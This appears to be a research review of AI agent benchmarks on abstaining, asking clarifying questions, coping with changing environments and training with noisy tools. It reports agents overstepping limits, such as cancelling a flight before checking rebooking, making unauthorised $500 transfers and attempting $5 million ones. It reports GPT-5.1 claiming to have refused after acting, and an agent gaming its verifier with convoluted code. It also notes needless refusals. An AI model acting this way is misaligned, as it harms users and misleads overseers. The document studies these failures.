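On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks on which they should act and 59.1% of those on which they should abstain. If passing one version of a task were unrelated to passing the other, paired accuracy (passing both) would be about 0.806 × 0.591, or 48%, which is close to the actual average. The two results were also nearly unrelated within each model, so being able to do a task apparently gives a model little help in recognising when it shouldn't.

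Gemini 3 Flash was the most inclined to act, passing 91.7% of should-act tasks but 43.6% of should-abstain tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Its failures on should-act tasks may include some needless refusals as well as ordinary mistakes.

Paired accuracy on missing parameters ranged from 34.2% to 69.4%. The range was wider on conflicting constraints, from 14.6% for GPT-4o to 68.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. On those tasks, the models passed 90% of the versions where they should act but only 41% of the versions where they should stop. On conflicting evidence, no model got more than 40% of pairs right.

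As in RetryRealistic, agents coped better with explicit errors than with misleading data. On tasks whose ordinary version they could do, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 always stopped correctly when a necessary tool broke, but when evidence conflicted, they stopped in only 38% and 28% of cases, respectively. In 74% of failures in the three categories where the problem emerges during work, the agent had already received the tool result that should have made it stop.

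### Cancelling before checking

The order of actions can matter as much as the final decision. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to cancel an outbound flight and book a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent would first check whether such a seat exists. Some models cancelled the flight before discovering that there was no suitable replacement. They accurately told the user that the rebooking had failed, but the user no longer had a flight.

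In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the conditions for the new booking contradicted one another. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. Such cases are rare overall, but in 10.1% of attempts at tasks that involved changing something and where the model should have abstained, GPT-5.1 acted and then said it had refused.

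The agent would not lose the flight if it had to confirm that every later step was possible before starting an irreversible one. This rule would not be enough in a live system, where someone else could take the last seat between the check and the cancellation. The benchmark's sandboxes don't include this problem, because the fault is in place before the agent begins and only the agent's own actions change anything during the task.

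### Missing and irrelevant information

In AgentAbstain, the task ends when the agent asks a question, so the question is never answered. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent can get the missing information by asking. It also tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

The study uses 25 tasks from Toolathlon, an earlier test of long tasks in real applications, and 25 from APEX-Agents, which covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each task has 12 altered versions. Each version changes one of four things: the user's message, the written procedures, the context from earlier work or the description of the tools. The change removes something, adds something irrelevant or makes something incorrect. When a version lacks necessary information, a simulated user supplies it if the agent asks. For example, one version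 omits a figure needed to value an acquisition. The correct answer is still $5,871.6 million, but the agent has to ask for the figure to calculate it.

All ten models scored lower on the altered tasks. The average fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3 on APEX-Agents, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has almost the same general capability score, fell from 88.0 to 47.0.

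On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more damage than any other change. On APEX-Agents, irrelevant information was the most damaging of the three types overall, although incorrect procedures were slightly worse than any other single combination. These comparisons rest on five models and one attempt per altered task, but they suggest that training agents to ask for missing details would help more in some kinds of work than in others. For example, a banking agent whose file contains irrelevant information may need to ignore it rather than ask about it.

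Xu and colleagues also read 30 attempts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original. In 27 of them, the model never mentioned a possible problem. In 13, it accepted an incorrect value and used it in later steps. In the one attempt where it clearly identified a problem, it gave up without asking the user. These are selected failures from a single model that lost an unusually large share of its score, so the proportions may not apply to other models.

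### Whether training explains the gap

Neither benchmark shows that clean training environments cause these failures, because both projects tested finished models and didn't control how developers had trained them. Liu and colleagues conclude that restraint needs its own training objective, but a gap between acting and abstaining could also come from pretraining data or later training to be helpful.

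A connection is still plausible. When developers write each request to fit a chain of tool calls that has already worked, they produce only what AgentAbstain calls should-act tasks. An agent never needs to ask a question while training on these tasks, and a reward for completion alone gives it no reason to stop. The closest thing to causal evidence is that Lv and colleagues saw refusals drop after supervised training on examples that contained none.

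Newer generations of models also don't consistently get better at abstaining. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, accuracy at abstaining rose by 13 points across Claude generations and 22 points across Gemini generations. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek families improved at acting but got worse at abstaining. Models can therefore improve at ordinary tasks without becoming worse at abstaining, though explaining the difference between families would require details of their training.

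A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one only on tasks where the agent should act and the other on complete pairs, then compare them on new pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest using their pairs as training data but haven't done so.

### Rewarding useful questions

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can teach a model to ask good questions. They left the agent unchanged and trained a separate *clarifier*, a small language model (1.7 billion parameters). After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and the tool's result, then asks the user a question or stays silent.

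The reward depends on how much the user's answer helps a model predict what the user really wants. If x is the conversation so far, Q the question, A the answer and G the user's true goal, written as L tokens (words or parts of words), the reward is

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L.

Suppose the average log-probability of a token in the goal is −1.2 before the question. If the answer raises it to −1.0, the reward is 0.2. If the exchange only adds clutter and lowers it to −1.3, the reward is −0.1. If the clarifier stays silent, the reward is zero. The training method, a variant of GRPO, compares several candidate questions at the same point in a conversation, so silence has the advantage when every question would be unhelpful. During training, the simulated user gives useful details only when asked a specific, relevant question. Otherwise the clarifier could get rewards by asking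 something vague and letting the user explain everything.

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on retail tasks and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, all with vague initial requests. The table gives the average of the two success rates for a small agent, Qwen3-8B.

| Clarifier | Tasks solved | Clarifications per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
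| Trained to ask questions that a model judges good | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the agent gets the full request at the start | 18.0% | 0 |

The clarifier learned to ask fewer and more useful questions. It recovered nearly all the benefit of a complete request, but this benefit was small because the agent usually failed even with full information. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one, with 0.3 extra steps per task. All five improved, but a gain of two or three points on this many tasks is only a few more successes.

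With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, training the 8-billion-parameter clarifier barely changed the average success rate, which was 39.6% before training and 39.7% after. But training reduced the number of questions per task from 2.7 to 0.7, which saved the user time.

The method has limits on the problems in AgentAbstain. The clarifier considers a question only after the agent has used a tool, so if the first call cancels a flight, the question comes too late. The reward also depends on the user having one true goal that the developer knows. That works when a detail is missing, but a user who makes a contradictory request may have no single goal. And because Deng and colleagues didn't train the agent itself, their results don't show whether the agent would learn when to ask.

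### The cost of needless questions

Asking too many questions can make an agent less successful as well as more tiresome to use. When Deng and colleagues gradually raised the number of questions allowed, the average success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra exchanges distracted the agent. They don't report how often the clarifier asked questions it already had enough information to answer.

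In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) measured this more directly, using prompts instead of training. In about half of the tasks, the request lacked a detail, such as what to put in a container or where to put a mug. Before each action, the agent rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1, and had to ask for clarification when the rating reached a set threshold. The table shows results for two models on the household tasks, with the rates of needless questions calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

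| Model and threshold | Asked when a detail was missing | Asked when nothing was missing | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, 0.5 | 93% | About 65% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, 0.75 | 98% | About 25% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.1, 0.5 | 48% | About 3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.1, 0.75 | 4% | About 0% | 31.0% |

A higher threshold made DeepSeek interrupt less and succeed more often, but it almost stopped GPT-5.1 from asking questions. Each result comes from a single run of 100 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but no single threshold suited both models. Prompting worked less well on shopping tasks with missing details such as colour or material. At the 0.5 threshold, nearly three-quarters of the tasks on which GPT-5.1 asked for clarification already included the necessary details. Thinking about uncertainty may also distract models from the task. Across five models and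 five benchmarks, the success rate fell from 28.6% with a simple confidence prompt to 27.0% with Matsnev's method.

These scores count every needless question as equally bad, but users would mind some more than others. Someone buying a shirt may be happy with any colour and find the question annoying, whereas an unnecessary question before cancelling a flight does little harm compared with a wrong cancellation. An agent should therefore ask more readily when its next action can't be undone. The models in AgentAbstain showed almost no such difference. On tasks where they should have abstained, they refused or asked in 63% of attempts when the task involved changing something and 62% when it was only a request for information.

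## What happens when the world changes during a task

In AgentAbstain, any fault is in place before the agent starts work. In real use, a plan that was sound when the agent made it can become useless ten minutes later because a road has closed or another customer has taken the last seat.

A change in the environment during a task is harder to handle than a tool that fails at random. After a random error, the agent can repeat the call, and everything it learned earlier is still true. But a change in the environment may make an earlier result false, often without causing an error, so the agent has to decide when to check again.

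Suppose the airline agent finds a free seat, then spends 20 steps on the rest of the request. If there is a 2% chance at each step that someone else takes the seat, the chance that it is still free is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If a failed booking is 20 times as bad as a second look, looking again is worthwhile once the chance that the seat is gone exceeds 1/20, which happens after three steps. But the agent needs some idea of how quickly things change. In an environment where nothing happens unless the agent acts, a second look always returns the same answer and wastes a step.

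If seats disappear at a constant 2% per step, the environment is still stationary, like the one with the search tool that fails one time in ten. If a rival airline cancels its flights and the rate jumps to 20%, the environment is no longer stationary, and the agent's estimate of how often to check for seats is out of date.

### How STT-Arena changes a task

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can replan after a sudden change. The benchmark has 227 tasks and nine kinds of change, which involve time (a booking window that expires), place (a closed route), or both (an outage at one hub that disrupts stock across a region). After the change, 197 tasks are supposed to remain solvable and 30 become impossible.

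Each task contains a trigger with a condition and an effect. The software checks the condition when the agent makes a particular query. If it holds, the software rewrites the stored data and then returns a normal answer based on the new data. Some triggers fire once, while others keep firing until the agent takes the right recovery step.

The agent isn't told when the world changes. It can notice that an answer differs from an earlier one, or that a later action fails. It can also question a simulated user, who answers but doesn't volunteer that anything has changed.

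Before admitting a task, Hui and colleagues have one language model write a plan that would work if nothing changed. A second model checks that the trigger fires at the right point and has the intended effect, and that the original plan then fails. A task can be admitted without a successful run of a revised plan. Three people reviewed the 197 final tasks, but a working solution for each would be stronger evidence that the tasks are solvable.

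When the agent finishes, code compares the final data with a checklist. Any recovery that works can pass, though this check can't always distinguish an agent that noticed the change from one that was lucky. For impossible tasks, a language model reads the whole attempt and checks whether the agent recognised the problem and told the user.

### An insulin delivery

One published design involves shipping insulin from a hub to a downtown clinic. The task could go as follows:

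| Step | What the agent does | What it learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Creates a shipment and checks the clinic's hours | The clinic is open from 8:00 to 17:00 |
| 2 | Assigns a refrigerated vehicle, plans the route and dispatches it | The vehicle is on its way |
| 3 | Checks the clinic's hours again | The clinic now closes at 12:00 |
| 4 | Checks the shipment or asks the user about the deadline | The insulin must arrive by 10:00 |
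| 5 | Recalls the vehicle and marks the insulin for reassignment | The first plan is cancelled |
| 6 | Creates a new shipment with a faster vehicle and a direct route | The new vehicle is on its way |
| 7 | Registers the delivery before 10:00 | The clinic has the insulin |

The checklist for this task covers the shipment record, the refrigerated vehicle, the clinic's place on the route, receipt before 10:00 and delivery within the new hours. An agent that stopped after step 2 would have a plan that was valid for the clinic's old hours.

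The trigger shortens the clinic's hours only if the agent checks them while the vehicle is on the road, whereas a real clinic would close early either way. Time is also simplified, because the agent enters the delivery time itself. The design also contains a mistake, since the user wants the insulin delivered before 8:00 but the clinic doesn't open until then.

### Scores

Hui and colleagues tested 20 existing models three times each, with at most 50 turns per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved for each of eight of these models.

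| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6 | 30.4 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.2 | 29.9 | 19.8 | 58.9 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 35.2 | 23.4 | 15.3 | 41.1 | 27.3 |
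| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.7 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

The other twelve models, including some from the Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax families, scored between 12.5% and 31.4%. Stronger models have come out since, and the gaps among the top five are small for a set of 227 tasks.

To check whether models scored low because of the changes or because the tasks were hard anyway, Hui and colleagues removed the triggers, adjusted the checklists and retested four models. All four did better without the changes, and their ranking was different. More attempts helped, but the best model tested with eight attempts per task still solved fewer than half of the tasks.

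Most of the larger models did better on impossible tasks than on easy ones, but this may not mean they are good at knowing when to stop. To stop correctly, an agent only has to recognize that the task is impossible and tell the user, whereas recovering may take many correct steps. The benchmark also has no matched pairs like AgentAbstain's, so an agent that gave up whenever its first plan failed would do well on the impossible tasks.

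Models handled expired windows and moved resources fairly well. They did worse when priorities changed order, a route closed, or one failure caused others further along.

### Three ways to miss a change

Hui and colleagues compared successful attempts with failed ones and found three recurring patterns. They call the first dominant but don't report how often each occurs.

The first failure is acting on an outdated state. The agent keeps to its old plan and repeats similar calls instead of checking the current state. In the published example, an agent has to start irrigating a field at 7:00. It assumes that a schedule exists, gets a "not found" error, and guesses more than 20 other names for it, but never considers creating one. The example is imperfect because nothing in it shows that a schedule ever existed. The agent kept relying on an assumption, which leads to the same behaviour as relying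 on an old observation.

An agent may also notice a failure but mistake its cause. One agent was booking a flight from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new rule barred the passenger from that connection. The booking tool returned a message that the passenger was ineligible for the route. The agent reformatted the passenger number several times, then blamed a temporary fault with the seat and tried again. It finally chose a connection through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied. Retrying makes sense after a temporary fault, but here it only delayed the search for a route outside the restricted area.

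The remaining pattern is failing to check the result after adapting. An agent had to send 500 vaccine doses to a clinic, but a cold-storage failure ruled out the first warehouse. The agent found 320 doses at a second warehouse, dispatched them, received a success message and declared the task complete. A third warehouse had 200 doses, enough to cover the missing 180. The agent responded sensibly to the change but treated a successful call as a finished task, much like the phone agents that rarely checked whether their taps had worked.

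### Training on changing tasks

Hui and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks of this kind. It first learned by imitating 2,212 recorded attempts, which a language model had edited to remove blind retries, add a fresh look at the environment after a change, and add a final check. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. On solvable tasks, its reward was the share of checks it passed. On impossible tasks, it earned 1 for recognising and reporting the problem, the same reward as for a complete solution to a solvable task.

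| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.3 | 9.5 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Imitation, unedited attempts | 28.2 | 16.9 | 11.9 | 47.0 | 23.1 |
| Imitation, edited attempts | 26.8 | 17.4 | 13.6 | 61.1 | 25.1 |
| Edited attempts, then reinforcement learning | 29.1 | 19.9 | 14.1 | 64.4 | 27.2 |

Most of the gain came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added about two points. Editing the attempts cut the average number of calls from 32.7 to 15.3. It barely changed the overall success rate on the solvable tasks (19.5% before editing, 19.6% after), so nearly all of its benefit to the score came from the impossible tasks.

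The final model scored higher overall than several much larger ones, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 26.3%, but its strength on impossible tasks inflates its overall score. On the 197 solvable tasks, it scored 21.5%, up from 10.7% before training but well below Claude Opus 4.6 at 32.8%. It improved on both kinds of task, so it didn't simply learn to refuse.

One pipeline, using a large Qwen model, generated both the training and test tasks, with the same kinds of change in each. The Qwen model also simulated the user and judged the impossible tasks. The results are good evidence that a small model can learn to handle familiar kinds of change, but Hui and colleagues didn't test theirs on changes from another source.

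### Paying to look again

In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game, the player must collect three keys and reach a door but sees only the 25 squares around it. The player can use energy to see further or to reveal hidden squares, but its moves fail more often when energy runs low.

The game combines four difficulties: a partial view, a changing environment, unreliable signals and changes in the player's own abilities. The mode and the player's abilities shift periodically, hazards spread to neighbouring squares, and the player jumps to another location every 50 steps. A map that was accurate at step 10 may therefore mislead the player at step 60. The player may also misread up to a fifth of the squares it sees.

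| Games won | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The four stronger models did most of their scanning, which carried a penalty, in the first few steps and then almost stopped, although they were told in the instructions that the environment could change and could see each shift in a log. They still saw nearby squares without scanning, so scanning less isn't always a mistake. GPT-5 mini scanned the most at the start and finished its successful games in the fewest steps, but it never had the highest success rate, and on the two smaller grids it had the lowest of the four.

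We can't tell from these scores how much the changes hurt performance. Each model played only 50 games per grid size, with all four difficulties active. The stronger models' successful games averaged 23 to 85 steps, so many ended before the player's abilities changed at step 100. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied some factors separately, including spreading hazards and sudden jumps, but ran only five games per setting.

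### A clock that keeps running

Both of these designs pause the environment while the model generates text. Meta's Agents Research Environments, a platform introduced in *ARE* (2025), keeps the clock running, so a message can arrive or a deadline can pass before the agent has chosen its next action.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,120 scenarios built on the platform, set on a simulated phone with 12 apps. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, and to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The verifier compares every change the agent makes with a reference solution and checks the timing where it matters. An agent that makes a wrong change and then corrects it fails, though it might pass a check of the final data alone. Looking things up carries no penalty apart from the time it takes.

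On the time-sensitive tasks, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 0% when the time it spent generating text was counted and 34.4% when it was not. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 8.1% to 26.7% with the same change. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be faster, but an agent that reasons longer about whether its information is current may still let that information go out of date.

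By default, the agent gets notifications about new emails, messages and cancelled rides, but not about new items in the shop. If a user wants a pair of shoes as soon as they are in stock, the agent has to keep checking the shop instead of waiting for a notification.

Not every Gaia2 event is independent of the agent. In the tasks designed to test adaptability, the important events follow from something the agent did, such as a friend's reply suggesting a different property to view. The request also mentions that this might happen, so the agent knows what to watch for. Even so, GPT-5 at its highest setting solved only 40.4% of these tasks, compared with 69.2% of those that mainly require a long series of actions. (In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) have users switch goals partway through, but there the request changes and the world doesn't.)

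| | STT-Arena | Grid game | Gaia2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What causes a change | A query made when a condition holds | The passing of steps | The clock or an earlier event |
| How the agent finds out | A new answer or a failed action | A log and the view around it | Notifications for some events, queries for others |
| Cost of looking again | One of 50 turns | Energy for a wider view | Time |

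With the same starting state and random seed, Meta's platform repeats the same scheduled events, so an agent could learn when they happen, for example that the flight search always fails at 14:00. Developers who train on such scenarios would need to vary the events and their timing. Froger and colleagues used their verifier as a training reward and found that the agent learned to fool an early version by filling its answers with complicated code. They fixed this by adding a style check, but don't report whether training made the agent better at handling change.

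## Adding noise during training in LongCat and NoisyAgent

The most direct way to prepare an agent for unreliable tools and confusing customers is to include both in its training. Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, trained LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 this way and released it in January 2026 as an open-weight model with 560 billion parameters. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the method in only a few paragraphs. Chen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on LongCat, described it more fully in May 2026 under the name NoisyAgent and tested it on smaller models.

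Both projects start from clean tasks built around a working chain of tool calls, as in other tool-calling environments. They then add noise without changing the tasks' goals.

### Seven kinds of noise

Chen and colleagues sort the noise by whether it comes from the user or a tool. The examples below apply their categories to the airline.

| Source | Kind | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Ambiguous | "Put me on something earlier", with no date |
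| User | Inconsistent | Asks for an aisle seat, then complains that it isn't a window |
| User | Redundant | Explains at length what the trip is for |
| Tool | Failed | The flight search returns an error |
| Tool | Incomplete | The search finds three flights, but the result breaks off after two |
| Tool | Misleading | The search gives the wrong departure time |
| Tool | Redundant | The search adds pages of details about the aircraft |

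The paper's appendix also lists "out-of-scope" user noise but doesn't explain it.

The language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generates the noise. Before the task starts, it rewrites the simulated user's instructions to change the user's behaviour. During the rollout, it alters a random selection of tool results before the agent reads them. The noise includes error messages as well as misleading and incomplete results, which are silent failures.

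In the formal description, the noise affects only what the agent sees. The database still holds the right departure time, and a second search can find it. Chen and colleagues don't say what happens when the noise replaces the result of a call that changes the database. If the booking goes through but the agent reads an error, a retry could book the seat twice. Real services have the same problem after a timeout, so it would be useful to know whether training included such cases.

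### Separate groups for clean and noisy rollouts

The agent attempts each task many times, as in ordinary GRPO, but some of these rollouts are clean and the rest are noisy. The training software calculates each rollout's advantage by comparing it only with others of the same type.

Suppose the agent attempts the airline task eight times, four with noise and four without. It succeeds in three of the clean rollouts and one of the noisy ones. A single group of eight would have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With separate groups, the means are 0.75 and 0.25, and both standard deviations are about 0.43.

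| Rollout | Number | Advantage in one group of eight | Advantage in separate groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean success | 3 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | 1 | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | 1 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | 3 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

In the single group, the advantages of the noisy rollouts add up to −2 and those of the clean rollouts to +2. Training would therefore discourage whatever the agent tends to do under noise, including sensible steps such as repeating a failed search, and encourage whatever it does without noise. Separate groups remove this bias because the advantages in each group add up to zero. They also give the largest advantage to the one rollout that succeeded despite the noise.

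The difference is clearer if all four clean rollouts succeed and all four noisy ones fail. Computing advantages over a single group would give every clean rollout +1 and every noisy one −1, even though the agent might have behaved identically in all eight until the noise appeared. With separate groups, every advantage is zero.

Separation doesn't remove all the luck. One noisy rollout may lose an unimportant search result while another loses the only one that matters, and the software still compares the two. Larger groups help to average this out. (Chen and colleagues give two figures for the size of a group: 64 rollouts per task in the main text and 32 in the appendix, which also halves the number of tasks in a batch, from 32 to 16.)

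### When the noise increases

Training begins without noise. The software then tracks the gap

Δ = (success rate in clean rollouts) − (success rate in noisy rollouts)

for each type of noise, using the same tasks for both rates. When Δ falls below 0.05, it treats the agent as having adapted. It then raises the share of noisy rollouts and makes the noise harder, with more frequent tool faults or more awkward users. Noisy rollouts never exceed half of the total.

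If the agent succeeds in 62% of clean rollouts and 54% of noisy ones, the gap is 0.08 and the noise level stays the same. Once the noisy success rate reaches 58%, the gap is 0.04 and the noise increases. The gap is only meaningful as an average over many tasks, because with 16 clean and 16 noisy rollouts on a single task, one extra success changes it by 0.0625, which is more than the threshold.

A small gap can also mean that the agent is bad at the task. An agent that succeeds in 4% of its clean rollouts can't have a gap above 0.04, however badly it copes with noise, so the schedule would make its training even harder. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing tasks the model sometimes solves and by dropping groups in which every rollout gets the same reward.

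Within each stage of this schedule, the noise rate is constant, so the environment remains stationary. The agent never has to detect a tool becoming less reliable during a task.

### Results for LongCat

Meituan compared three versions of its model: one before reinforcement learning, one trained without noise and one trained with noise. It tested them on τ²-bench, the set of customer-service conversations, and on VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. It also made a noisy version of each benchmark.

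| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Training without noise also improved scores on the noisy tests, but much less than on the clean ones, so the gap between clean and noisy scores on τ²-bench grew from 20.0 to 24.9 points. Lv and colleagues saw the same pattern in their sandbox, where skill with working tools grew faster than skill with broken ones. Training with noise reduced the gap to 21.1 points without lowering the clean score, but the model still loses about a quarter of its score under noise.

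LongCat's advantage over other companies' models is slight. It scored 67.1 on the noisy τ²-bench, compared with 66.0 for GLM-4.7 and 65.0 for GPT-5.2. Meituan generated the test's noise with its own software, after the same analysis of real-world noise that shaped LongCat's training. LongCat had therefore trained on similar noise, which the other models may not have done.

### Results for NoisyAgent

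Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Their base method is GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits how far each update can move the model, using whole responses instead of single tokens. The fairest comparison is therefore GSPO without noise. The table gives the larger model's results on the airline tasks and its average over six domains (three from τ²-bench and three from VitaBench).

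| Qwen3-32B | Airline, noisy | Airline, clean | Six domains, noisy | Six domains, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not trained further | 31.5 | 38.0 | 21.5 | 28.7 |
| GSPO without noise | 39.0 | 46.5 | 27.5 | 35.9 |
| GSPO with noise | 46.0 | 49.5 | 32.1 | 37.7 |

Each agent attempted each of the 50 airline tasks four times, so the seven-point difference on the noisy version is 92 successes against 78, out of 200 attempts. Noise training also did better in each of the other five domains, and in all six with the smaller model, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests but don't report repeating the training.

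Ordinary training accounts for more than half of the improvement on noisy tasks, so an agent evidently learns to handle noise partly by getting better at the tasks themselves. Ordinary training raised the six-domain average from 21.5 to 27.5, and adding noise during training raised it another 4.7 points.

The gain on clean tasks is more surprising, though it is under two points. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise makes training harder and discourages the agent from relying on fragile habits. LongCat's clean scores rose by about one point, which is consistent with this explanation, but differences this small could easily have other causes.

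When tested with noise on retail tasks, the smaller model made 13.7 tool calls per task after training without noise and 11.4 after training with it, so training with noise hadn't simply taught it to repeat every call until one worked. The model trained with noise also wrote about twice as much text to the user, even when the test had no noise.

In one noisy retail task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse from two different orders. The untrained model found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then recommended desk lamps and discussed student discounts instead of making the returns. The noise-trained model made both returns. Chen and colleagues found 23 tasks in this domain that only the noise-trained model solved. In 78% of them, the untrained model collected the information it needed but never took the final step. The comparison doesn't include the model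 trained without noise, which may also have learned to complete these tasks.

### A test with the same kinds of noise

The noisy tasks come from *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Eight of the twelve people who wrote the NoisyAgent paper also worked on this benchmark. Like NoisyAgent, it divides noise into user noise and tool noise, with almost the same kinds of each. The results therefore provide little evidence about other kinds of faults, which other research on altered training data has examined more directly.

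To create the test noise, Wang and colleagues started with problems they found in logs of real conversations between users and agents. They then repeatedly revised the instructions for the noise-writing model, looking for the version that most reduced the score of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, without making the tasks unsolvable. They tested every agent with noise written under those same instructions.

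Wang and colleagues found that tool noise lowered every tested model's score on τ²-bench more than user noise did. GPT-5.2's score fell from 81% to 72% with user noise and to 61% with tool noise. Chen and colleagues report only one noisy score per domain, so it is unclear whether their agent improved mainly at handling vague customers, mainly at handling faulty tools, or at both.

It is also unclear how new the test tasks were to the agents. The main text of the NoisyAgent paper describes training on synthetic tasks, but according to the appendix, the training tasks came from τ²-bench and VitaBench, which also supply the tests. The appendix doesn't mention setting any tasks aside for testing. The agents trained without noise would have had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods still holds, but the absolute scores may be too high. LongCat's results are better evidence of performance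 on new tasks, since Meituan reports that the model's scores on these benchmarks rose during training on synthetic tasks alone.

### Which parts of the method matter

Chen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and retrained Qwen3-8B, testing it on food-delivery tasks.

| Version | Noisy tasks | Clean tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Noise at a fixed level throughout | 20.00 | 21.50 |
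| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

An agent trained with noise in every rollout did worse on noisy tasks than one trained without noise, and only slightly better than the untrained model. A developer who simply made the training tools unreliable could end up with an agent that is worse on all tasks, including noisy ones.

The gradual schedule matters much less. Without it, the score on noisy tasks fell by 1.5 points (six fewer successes in 400 attempts), which could be due to chance.

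None of these versions tests the effect of calculating advantages in separate groups. Removing the clean rollouts leaves only one group, so that comparison measures the value of having some clean practice. The removal probably changed the schedule too, because the software needs clean rollouts to measure the gap. The worked example's arithmetic for separate groups is sound, but measuring how much they help would require training an agent on mixed rollouts in a single group.

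### Random errors in a travel planner

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* describes a cruder experiment with a less encouraging result. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to plan trips with six search tools. Each tool call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. The researchers trained separate copies of the model at failure rates from 0 to 10%, without a clean group or a gradual increase in the failure rate.

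Agents trained with an error rate of up to 5% ended up doing about as well as the one trained without errors. At 10%, the agent learned more slowly and less steadily, and ended with a clearly lower success rate.

A 10% failure rate is much worse than it sounds, partly because each plan takes many tool calls. The successful examples that the models had imitated beforehand used about nine calls each. With nine calls, 37% of rollouts contain at least one error at a 5% failure rate, and 61% do at 10%. The researchers argue that errors stop the agent from completing plans, which leaves it with too few rewards to learn from. The training also compared eight rollouts of each task as a group, so a rollout that failed because of tool errors looked the same as one that failed because of bad planning.

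The researchers tested every agent with tools that always worked. This isolates the effect of unstable training, as they intended, but the experiment then measures the harm from noise and can't detect a benefit. The agent trained with 5% noise may have become much better at handling errors than the one trained with none, but a test without tool failures wouldn't show it.

The result is therefore compatible with Meituan's. In both cases, too much uncontrolled noise lowered scores on clean tasks, as it did for the delivery agent that had noise in every rollout. The two experiments differ in too many ways, including model size and kinds of noise, to show exactly how much noise is too much.

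The error message is also misleading, because it describes the tool as unavailable when the next call to it works at least 90% of the time. An agent that believed the message and gave up would lose its reward, while one that tried again would usually keep it. If training teaches the agent anything about this message, it is to disbelieve it, which would be a mistake when the tool really is unavailable.

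### Noise that never makes a task impossible

Meituan and Chen et al. both say, in almost the same words, that noise may make a task harder but must not make it unsolvable. They adopt this rule to avoid unreliable or misleading rewards, such as a 0 for an agent that did everything right.

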